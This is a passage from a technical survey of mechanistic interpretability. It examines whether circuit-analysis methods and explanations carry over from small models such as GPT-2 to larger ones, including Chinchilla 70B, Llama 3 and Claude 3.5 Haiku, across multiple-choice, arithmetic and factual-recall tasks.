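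| The same numbers hold | Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model, in part | The timing of the abrupt change and the later loss difference were similar across sizes, but the heads' effect on few-shot accuracy is not |

The similar timing comes from models that mostly saw the same text in the same order. None of these studies tested a frontier model. Even Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was already two years old.

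## Circuit methods applied to Chinchilla and other larger models

Researchers had searched for induction heads in a model with 66 billion parameters, but until 2023 they had traced whole circuits only in much smaller models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard methods to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, 5,120 in all, which is about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small. It was one of the strongest models when DeepMind announced it in 2022, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 by the time the study appeared.

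### From the right answer to its letter

The task came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each prompt gives a question and four options marked (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (". The model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, using six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well.

The smaller Chinchilla models can't do that step. The table gives their MMLU accuracy when researchers score the letter of the answer and when they score its text. Guessing would get 25%.

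| Model | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model evidently encodes a few of the answers but can't match them to letters. It also failed on artificial questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options is the same as a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that this had less to do with difficulty than with how rarely multiple-choice questions occur in the training text. Later results support this explanation. In a similar artificial test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Qwen2.5 0.5B answers every question correctly with less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's parameters, while GPT-2 small answers 6% correctly.

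The Chinchilla study therefore had no circuit from a smaller model to look for. It tested whether the methods would work and did not settle whether other models solve the task in the same way.

### Three methods and 45 components

Lieberum and colleagues began with logit attribution. If $f$ is the output of a head or MLP, its direct contribution to the final scores is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{r}\,W_U f$$

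where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores and $r$ is the size of the final residual stream, by which the model divides. They then subtracted the average over the four letters. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of A and 0.4 to each of B, C and D. The average is 0.8, so its net effect on A is 1.2. Because the scores are a sum, one run of the model gives this number for every component at once, which matters a great deal in a model of this size.

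Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. These were less than 1% of the model's components.

Attention patterns show roughly what the heads do. The most interesting ones, which Lieberum and colleagues named correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, or about equally to all four. A last group, late in the network, attends to the final few tokens and may amplify what earlier heads wrote there. Most of the 13 MLPs help strongly when one or two particular letters are right, and otherwise do little or even harm. So only some of the components behind Chinchilla's performance on the task follow a general rule.

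Direct effects don't include how later components respond, so the team also used activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on one question, replaced a component's output with the one it produced on a question with a different right answer, and measured how far the scores moved towards the second answer. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy and loss, which is good evidence that the list is nearly complete for the last stage of the computation.

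Patching single components gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference. When the right answer was B, patching in almost any of the 45 components lowered B's score on average. The researchers suspected that backup behaviour of the kind Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small was distorting the measurements, but did not test this.

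### How the correct letter heads choose

Chinchilla must mostly find the right answer somewhere other than the letter tokens and then look up its letter. The output heads attend to the letters and not to the option texts. This rules out the mechanism one might expect from induction heads, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its option and then fetches the letter from the right text. Each letter also comes before its own option, and a transformer passes information only forwards, so the token "B" can't hold anything about the text of option B.

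In patching experiments, head 18 in layer 24 had little direct effect on the scores but one of the largest total effects. It attends from the end of the prompt to the last words of the right option, and its output at the end of the prompt appears to direct the correct letter heads to the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues called this head and two similar ones content gatherers, a name Merullo and colleagues also gave to heads with a related role in GPT-2 medium's colour task. A diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthens the information at each letter's position about which letter it is. Lieberum and colleagues call their diagram of the full circuit a hypothesis, and they did not find out how the content gatherers identify the right option.

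The next step was to learn what information passes between these parts. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and in Chinchilla each is a vector of 128 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues collected both on 1,024 prompts and split each into its average and the remainder for that prompt:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q_\delta\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k_\delta + q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$$

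Only the last term contained significant information about which answer was right. The team then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and kept three of the 128 directions. Patching with these three-dimensional queries and keys had the same effect on Chinchilla's loss as patching with the full ones.

Three dimensions are expected because the keys form four clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and four points centred on their average never span more than three dimensions. The compression still shows that nearly nothing else about the prompt affects how the heads select among the letters.

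### What happened with other letters

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list. On this account, the query means "the second item", and the head attends to whichever label comes second. If so, it shouldn't matter what the labels are. They tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change | Result with three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | As good as the full queries and keys |
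| No introductory sentence | As good as the full queries and keys |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the effect on the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | No real test, since Chinchilla does the task badly |

The explanation therefore partly holds. With random letters, the queries and keys mostly point in similar directions to the original ones, so they still carry some general information about being the second item. But they are shorter, which weakens the match. If a query and a key both shrink to half their length, their dot product falls to a quarter. Some of the information must therefore be specific to the letters A to D. This is unsurprising, because the item labelled B in ordinary text is nearly always the second item, so a model gains little by representing the letter and the position separately.

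The methods succeeded more clearly than the explanation did. All three methods ran on Chinchilla and identified a small set of components, and patching confirmed that those components matter. The team found largely the same components using an artificial set of questions. But "Nth item in the list" is an incomplete explanation of what the heads do, and relying on it alone leads to wrong predictions when the labels change. Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

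Scale also made the work expensive. Nanda, one of the co-authors, wrote that nothing fundamental broke, but that the infrastructure was painful and the analysis took many months by hand. (He also came away slightly more optimistic about research on small models.)

### Whether the same methods win on every model

One successful case can't show which methods to trust on a new model. *MIB* compares them systematically on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, artificial multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with easy and hard versions. The benchmark includes the last two tasks because researchers had barely studied them.

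*MIB* defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component knocked out. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone has 3, and the knocked-out model has −4 because it now prefers the wrong answer. Then $f$ is 7/8, or 88%, whereas dividing 3 by 4 gives 75%.

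Each method ranks the model's connections by importance. *MIB* keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to all of them, calculates $f$ at each size, and measures the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. Lower is better. These are the scores for the name task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
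| Exact patching of every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Integrated gradients improve on attribution patching, the fast approximation mentioned earlier, by repeating the estimate at several points between the two prompts. Information flow routes keep a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, which requires no patching.

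The rankings of methods partly agree across models. Attribution patching with integrated gradients does well on all four, and methods that rank whole components do much worse than those that rank connections. But someone choosing a method by its GPT-2 small results alone could pick exact patching, which has the best score there and one of the worst on Qwen2.5, perhaps because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Information flow routes are weak on GPT-2 small but still easily beat a random ranking, while on Gemma and Llama they do worse than one.

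The ranking of the methods also changes with the task. On the hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, plain attribution patching scores 0.18 and the version with integrated gradients scores 0.22, so integrated gradients don't help here as they did on Qwen2.5, where the improvement was large. Every form of attribution patching leaves a larger gap on these questions than on the name task in the same model, which suggests that results on simple sentences overstate how well the method works.

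*MIB* also uses the idea of list position, proposing that a model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves the label there. The researchers test this with two questions. The first has options A to D, and the third option is right. The second uses different letters, and the second option is right. They take the part of the residual stream that supposedly holds the position and patch its value from the second question into the first. If the proposal is correct, the model should answer B to the first question.

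On the artificial questions, it gave the predicted answer in 93% of cases for Gemma, 91% for Llama and 100% for Qwen, at the best layer of each. On the easy science questions, the figures were 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama. The position explanation therefore seems to fit these small models considerably better than it fit Chinchilla.

However, the *MIB* figures come from a different test, distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to make the proposed explanation succeed. Lieberum and colleagues chose their directions only by how much the queries and keys varied along them, so their method was less likely to support a wrong explanation but more likely to miss the right directions. They also looked inside particular heads, while *MIB* searched the whole residual stream. Both results could be right if models represent the position and Chinchilla's heads read it mixed with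 other information about the letters. Nobody appears to have run the *MIB* test on Chinchilla.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Researchers often judge whether two circuits are the same by the connections they share. Jaccard overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one circuit consists of connections $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and another of $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$, they share two of the six distinct connections, so $J$ is 0.33, even though half of each circuit is in the other.

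Low overlap between circuits in two models does not necessarily show that the models work differently, because circuits for nearly the same task differ a great deal even within one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made several versions of four familiar tasks, for example by adding a third person to the name task, and looked for a separate circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the top 5% of connections and found that the average overlap between versions of one task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. For circuits of equal size, this means that they shared between 46% and 80% of their connections.

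Two random selections of 5% would have an overlap of about 0.03, so these circuits overlap far more than chance would predict. But the circuits for two tasks with little in common, arithmetic and tracking which object is in which box, still overlapped by 0.26. Different tasks therefore overlap only slightly less than versions of the same task, and a cross-model overlap of, say, 0.4 would be hard to interpret without these figures for comparison.

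The differences affected performance too. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for the two-person name task was 73% faithful on its own sentences but 42% faithful on sentences with three people. Such a drop doesn't always mean the model has switched mechanisms. Of 136 pairs of versions, Rai and colleagues found only seven in which neither circuit worked for the other version. They regard those seven as their best evidence of different mechanisms.

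High faithfulness can also be misleading. A search for one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions produced one that was 90% faithful on arithmetic and 85% on boxes. Separate circuits for the two tasks had almost no faithfulness on each other's questions at small sizes, so the combined circuit must contain at least two mechanisms. A researcher who found such a circuit in a large model could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

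### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

Counting shared connections between two models also requires a way to match their parts. In April 2026 Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, proposed learning the match. Their method starts from a list $s$ of importance scores, one for each head and MLP in the smaller model. A matrix $W$ converts them into scores for the larger model's components, and a further function turns each score into a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The method then runs the larger model with every component set to

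$$m\,a_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{corrupt}}$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ is its output on the original prompt and $a_{\text{corrupt}}$ its output on an altered one. Training adjusts $W$ until the larger model answers almost as it does on the original prompt while as few components as possible keep their original values.

Shao and colleagues used the six *MIB* tasks, counting addition, subtraction and the two ARC sets separately. In the strictest test, they trained $W$ on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. They scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, so here higher is better, and a random matrix gets 0.25. For Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the results were:

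| Task | Circuit found directly in the 3B model | Circuit predicted from the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ARC, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The prediction averages higher than the direct method, 0.44 to 0.38, but only because of arithmetic, where the direct method did no better than chance. On the other four tasks, the direct method averages 0.44 and the prediction 0.41, which is still good for a circuit taken from another model. The prediction does use information from the smaller model, because shuffling the scores in $s$ lowered the result on every task. On the easy ARC questions, though, the result fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so some of the score there came from $W$ alone.

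The predictions were much worse between other pairs of models. The next table covers multiple-choice questions and gives the best prediction from any training arrangement, including training on the same task. Shao and colleagues divide the predicted score by the direct score, which gives credit for the roughly 0.25 that a random matrix would get. The last column subtracts that baseline from both scores before dividing.

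| Models | Predicted | Direct | Recovery as published | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | About 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | About 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | About 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | About 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | About 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | About 6% |

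On Qwen2.5, the method recovers very little, even between models of fairly similar size. On Llama, the predicted scores hardly change from one pair of models to the next, and recovery falls because the direct method does twice as well on the 8B model as on the 3B. This counts against Shao and colleagues' suggestion that predictions can beat direct analysis because direct analysis becomes less reliable in bigger models. For these questions, the 3B model looks like an unusually weak comparison.

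The method can't yet help with closed models, because training $W$ means overwriting activations inside the larger model on tens of thousands of prompts, which requires the same access to weights as any other patching. It could save computation for someone who has that access and wants circuits for many tasks. The largest target so far is still a small open model, with 8 billion parameters.

### Levels reached

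Here the methods moved from small models to a large one, while the explanation moved the other way.

| Level | Models | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | GPT-2 small to Chinchilla 70B | Logit attribution, attention patterns and patching of single components, but exact patching of every connection was too slow for *MIB* at 2 billion parameters |
| The same kind of component exists | GPT-2 medium and Chinchilla 70B | Content gatherers, in related but different tasks |
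| The same explanation holds | Chinchilla 70B to models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, in part | A position in the list guides the choice of label, more cleanly in the small models than in Chinchilla |
| The same numbers hold | No test | The studies use different prompts, measures and units |

Most circuit studies stop at around 8 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues still list Chinchilla as a notable exception. Since the Chinchilla study, the main work above that size has been Anthropic's, which traces attribution graphs in its Claude models.

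## Arithmetic and factual recall, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was then selling. Some of the graphs cover addition and factual recall, which researchers had already studied in small open models. This allows a rare comparison between explanations of small models and explanations of a production model.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

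Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with two digits above 32. If $Y$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the digits $y$, their measure is

$$\sum_{y>Y} p_y - \sum_{y\le Y} p_y$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The model scored 0.817.

To find the circuit, they used path patching with a copy of each sentence whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, including wrong ones. They found seven attention heads and the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11). The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. The MLPs do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the later years, the one in layer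 11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty, and the one in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three.

Each neuron in layer 10's MLP makes a fixed set of years more or less likely, by an amount that depends on the start year. The neurons compare two numbers only through their combined effect, and the ten most important of the 3,072 are enough for a rough comparison. When Hanna and colleagues ran everything outside the circuit on the 01 sentences, the score was 0.727, about 89% of the original.

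The circuit works on some other prompts too. It kept 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On rising lists of numbers it kept only 67.8%, or 90.3% after the researchers added an MLP and two heads. But GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. If a war ended in 1732 and the model has to give the year it started, it predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic, and point out that the MLPs could work as a lookup table.

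They left larger models for later work. Tigges and colleagues included this task in their Pythia study. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, may help the models do the task, but the researchers checked the algorithm in detail only for the name task.

### Two accounts of addition

Two papers studied addition in almost the same models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models treat each number in the experiments as one token.

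| Model | Accuracy for numbers up to 99, with instructions (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Accuracy for numbers up to 300, without instructions (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | 98.0% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | Not tested | 97% |

Both teams looked for mechanisms using sums that the model got right, so the second study explains a minority of the sums tested on GPT-J and Pythia.

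The teams agree that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the answer. They disagree about how the MLPs do this.

Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics". They treat an MLP as a memory of keys and values, in which neuron $n$ has a key that determines how active it is and a value that it adds to the residual stream:

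$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the neuron's activity and $v_n$ is its value. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its value raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to odd numbers, to a certain digit in a certain place, or to two equal numbers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

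The researchers wrote a program to match neurons to rules of this kind, and it found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Some of these labels are probably loose, because a match required only 60% overlap and the list of possible rules was long. The knockout experiments are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and did less harm to other problems. Removing neurons whose rules applied to a given problem also did far more harm than removing the same number of other neurons. This effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in the two Llama models than in GPT-J and Pythia.

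Kantamneni and Tegmark propose something closer to an algorithm. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several dials:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

That makes nine quantities, and they call the resulting shape a generalised helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Patching in the model's full activation raised it by 8.34, and patching in only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09.

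On their account, GPT-J adds by turning the dials. Heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The middle step could use the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They traced the components in detail only in GPT-J. Patching in the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which they suspect is due to its different type of MLP. The helix also does worse than the nine-direction baseline on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so it is mainly an explanation of addition and subtraction.

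### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are built from features instead of neurons and heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the model.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

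$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ determines what they write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what Anthropic calls a replacement model.

The replacement is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on easier text. For each prompt, they therefore add error terms that make up the difference, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's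 output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

Fixing those values makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If feature $s$ has an activity of 2 and its connection to feature $t$ has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to $t$. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges are these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

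The graphs show what information passes between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. The name task consists mostly of choosing where to attend, so such a graph would leave out much of the explanation. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This is an informal estimate by the people who built the method. Their published examples are all successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small part of the mechanism.

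Anthropic calls Haiku a frontier model but released it in October 2024 as its lightweight model, so it's a borderline case under the definition used here.

### One sum in three models

Suppose a model has to complete "36 + 59 =". On Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J adds the positions on each dial:

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
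| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

The last dial alone would identify the number if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial of 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

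On the heuristics account, Llama 3 8B reaches the answer by combining small effects from many neurons. One neuron might raise the scores of all the numbers from 90 to 99, and another the scores of all the numbers that end in 5. Only 95 gets both increases, and neurons for odd numbers or other ranges add to its lead.

Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths in Haiku, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. The second path uses features that respond to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9 and favour answers ending in 5. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to 88–97, the answer must be 95.

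All three accounts therefore have the model combine the sum's rough size with its exact last digit, rather than add the units and carry the one, as children learn to do. The accounts agree substantially, although they cover models from different developers and rely on different methods.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the same activity. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 implements a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, as part of the helix does. The substantive disagreement is over whether the model first builds a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, or whether separate rules promote answers directly. Haiku's features for pairs of digits look more like separate rules. However, a transcoder describes everything in terms of a few active features, so it might well break a continuous periodic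 representation into a set of rules. Nobody appears to have tested for the helix in Haiku.

### Where a fact is stored

GPT-2 small recalls few facts, so early research on factual recall used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave the models prompts to complete with a fact about a named subject, such as the city where a landmark stands. They added noise to the subject's tokens until the model lost the answer, then restored internal values one at a time from a run without the noise. In the early part of the computation, restoring the middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer.

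They concluded that these MLPs store facts as keys and values, with the subject as the key. The MLP adds the stored facts about the subject to the residual stream. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described the later steps. Information about which attribute the prompt asks for moves to the last token, and attention heads then retrieve that attribute from the subject.

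Meng and colleagues also used this picture to edit facts. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they changed the output matrix of one MLP from $W$ to $\hat W$ so that

$$\hat W k_* = v_*$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the Eiffel Tower and $v_*$ a value that leads to the answer "Rome", while disturbing other keys as little as possible. The edited models usually gave the new answer, even to reworded prompts.

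A successful edit to an MLP doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this connection using GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they compared how strongly the restoration experiment pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where the restoration experiment suggested the fact wasn't stored. This makes sense, since a change anywhere along the path to the output can override a fact without altering the place where it is stored. The result weakens the evidence from editing, but the restoration experiments still show that the middle MLPs matter.

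Editing has also been less dependable than the first results suggested. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) write in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that the key-value view made edits possible, but that changing a model's factual knowledge has proved challenging. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists knowledge editing among the safety applications of interpretability.

### When a prompt contradicts a fact

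A prompt can contradict a fact that a model has learned. Ortu and colleagues studied this conflict in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They reported that a few attention heads determine the outcome in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, is one of the few direct replications in this field. The researchers first had to rebuild the prompt sets. Every prompt was supposed to concern a fact that the model could recall, but GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia 9,137. The new sets have 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama 3.1 8B.

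Most of the original findings held in the first two models. Attention heads influenced the choice more than MLPs did, and a few heads in the later layers had most of the effect. The heads that favoured the fact lowered the score of the copied word and did little to raise the score of the true one. The two heads that the researchers adjusted in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, are the negative name movers from the name circuit, and they do much the same job in both tasks.

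The main test multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers boosted the two heads that most favoured the fact and, in a separate test, switched off the one that most favoured the copy. The table gives factual answers as a share of all answers that were either the fact or the copy.

| Model and prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
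| GPT-2 small, question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | 15% | 22% |

The intervention that greatly changed GPT-2 small's answers had little effect on Llama. The competition was still visible in Llama, but the researchers found no small group of heads that controlled it. Llama may spread the work over more heads, or the method may have missed the heads responsible, because it reads each layer's output as if it were the model's final prediction. In Llama, this approach showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the two words' final scores did not appear until the last layer.

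In the second row, the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). This alone raised GPT-2 small's factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as adjusting the heads did. Much of the original "competition" was evidently the model continuing a sentence it had just seen. The 94% also overstates the adjusted model's accuracy, because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions, to which the model gave some third answer. The model answered 64% of all the questions factually.

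The results also depended on subject matter. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 small concerned vehicles or electronics, and many of these products carry their maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could find the right answer in the prompt. For these topics and telecommunications, adjusting the two heads made most answers factual, but in every other category the model still mostly copied the false word. The original study also reported that the fact is encoded at the subject's tokens, consistent with Meng and colleagues' account. The replication attributed this result in GPT-2 small largely to the product names and did not find the pattern in Pythia 6.9B.

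### Two-step recall in Haiku

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku might look up one and then the other, or it might have memorised the answer as a single fact.

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

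The researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because the swap should not produce California's capital in a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin". For some places outside the United States, the substituted features had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

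The result fits the idea that a model looks up a fact about a subject and passes it on to later steps. It doesn't settle the dispute about where the weights store facts, because the graph only traces which features activate which others.

### Recognising a name

A model also needs some way to detect whether it can recall facts about a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one using the free sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found some features that are active on known names, meaning those the model can recall facts about, and others that are active on unknown names. These features worked across names of films, cities, songs and sports players. In chat models, strengthening the features for unknown names made the model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening those for known names made it invent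 facts about people who don't exist. The features for unknown names also reduced the attention that later heads paid to the name, which would keep those heads from retrieving facts about it.

Lindsey and colleagues described a similar mechanism in Haiku a few months later. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. Haiku therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines to answer one about an invented person. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the name features can still suppress the declining ones, and the model makes up an answer.

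Both studies found features for recognising a name and showed that changing them alters whether the model answers, but the mechanisms may differ. Haiku declines by default and recognising a name turns that default off, while the Gemma study emphasises features that respond to unfamiliar names and interrupt recall. The two methods could also be detecting different parts of one mechanism, because attribution graphs leave out changes in attention, which were central to the Gemma result.

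### Levels reached

| Level | Number tasks | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Neuron knockouts in Llama 3 70B, and attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs in Haiku, but adjusting a few heads had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B |
| The same kind of component or feature exists | Components for rough size and last digit, from GPT-J to Haiku | Features for known names, from Gemma 2 2B to Haiku |
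| The same explanation holds | Heuristics up to Llama 3 70B and, in part, Haiku; greater-than has no detailed test above GPT-2 small | In part for known names in Haiku; the location of stored facts is in dispute even in GPT-J |
| The same numbers hold | No test in Haiku | No: the gain from adjusting heads was 41 percentage points in GPT-2 small and 7 in Llama 3.1 8B |

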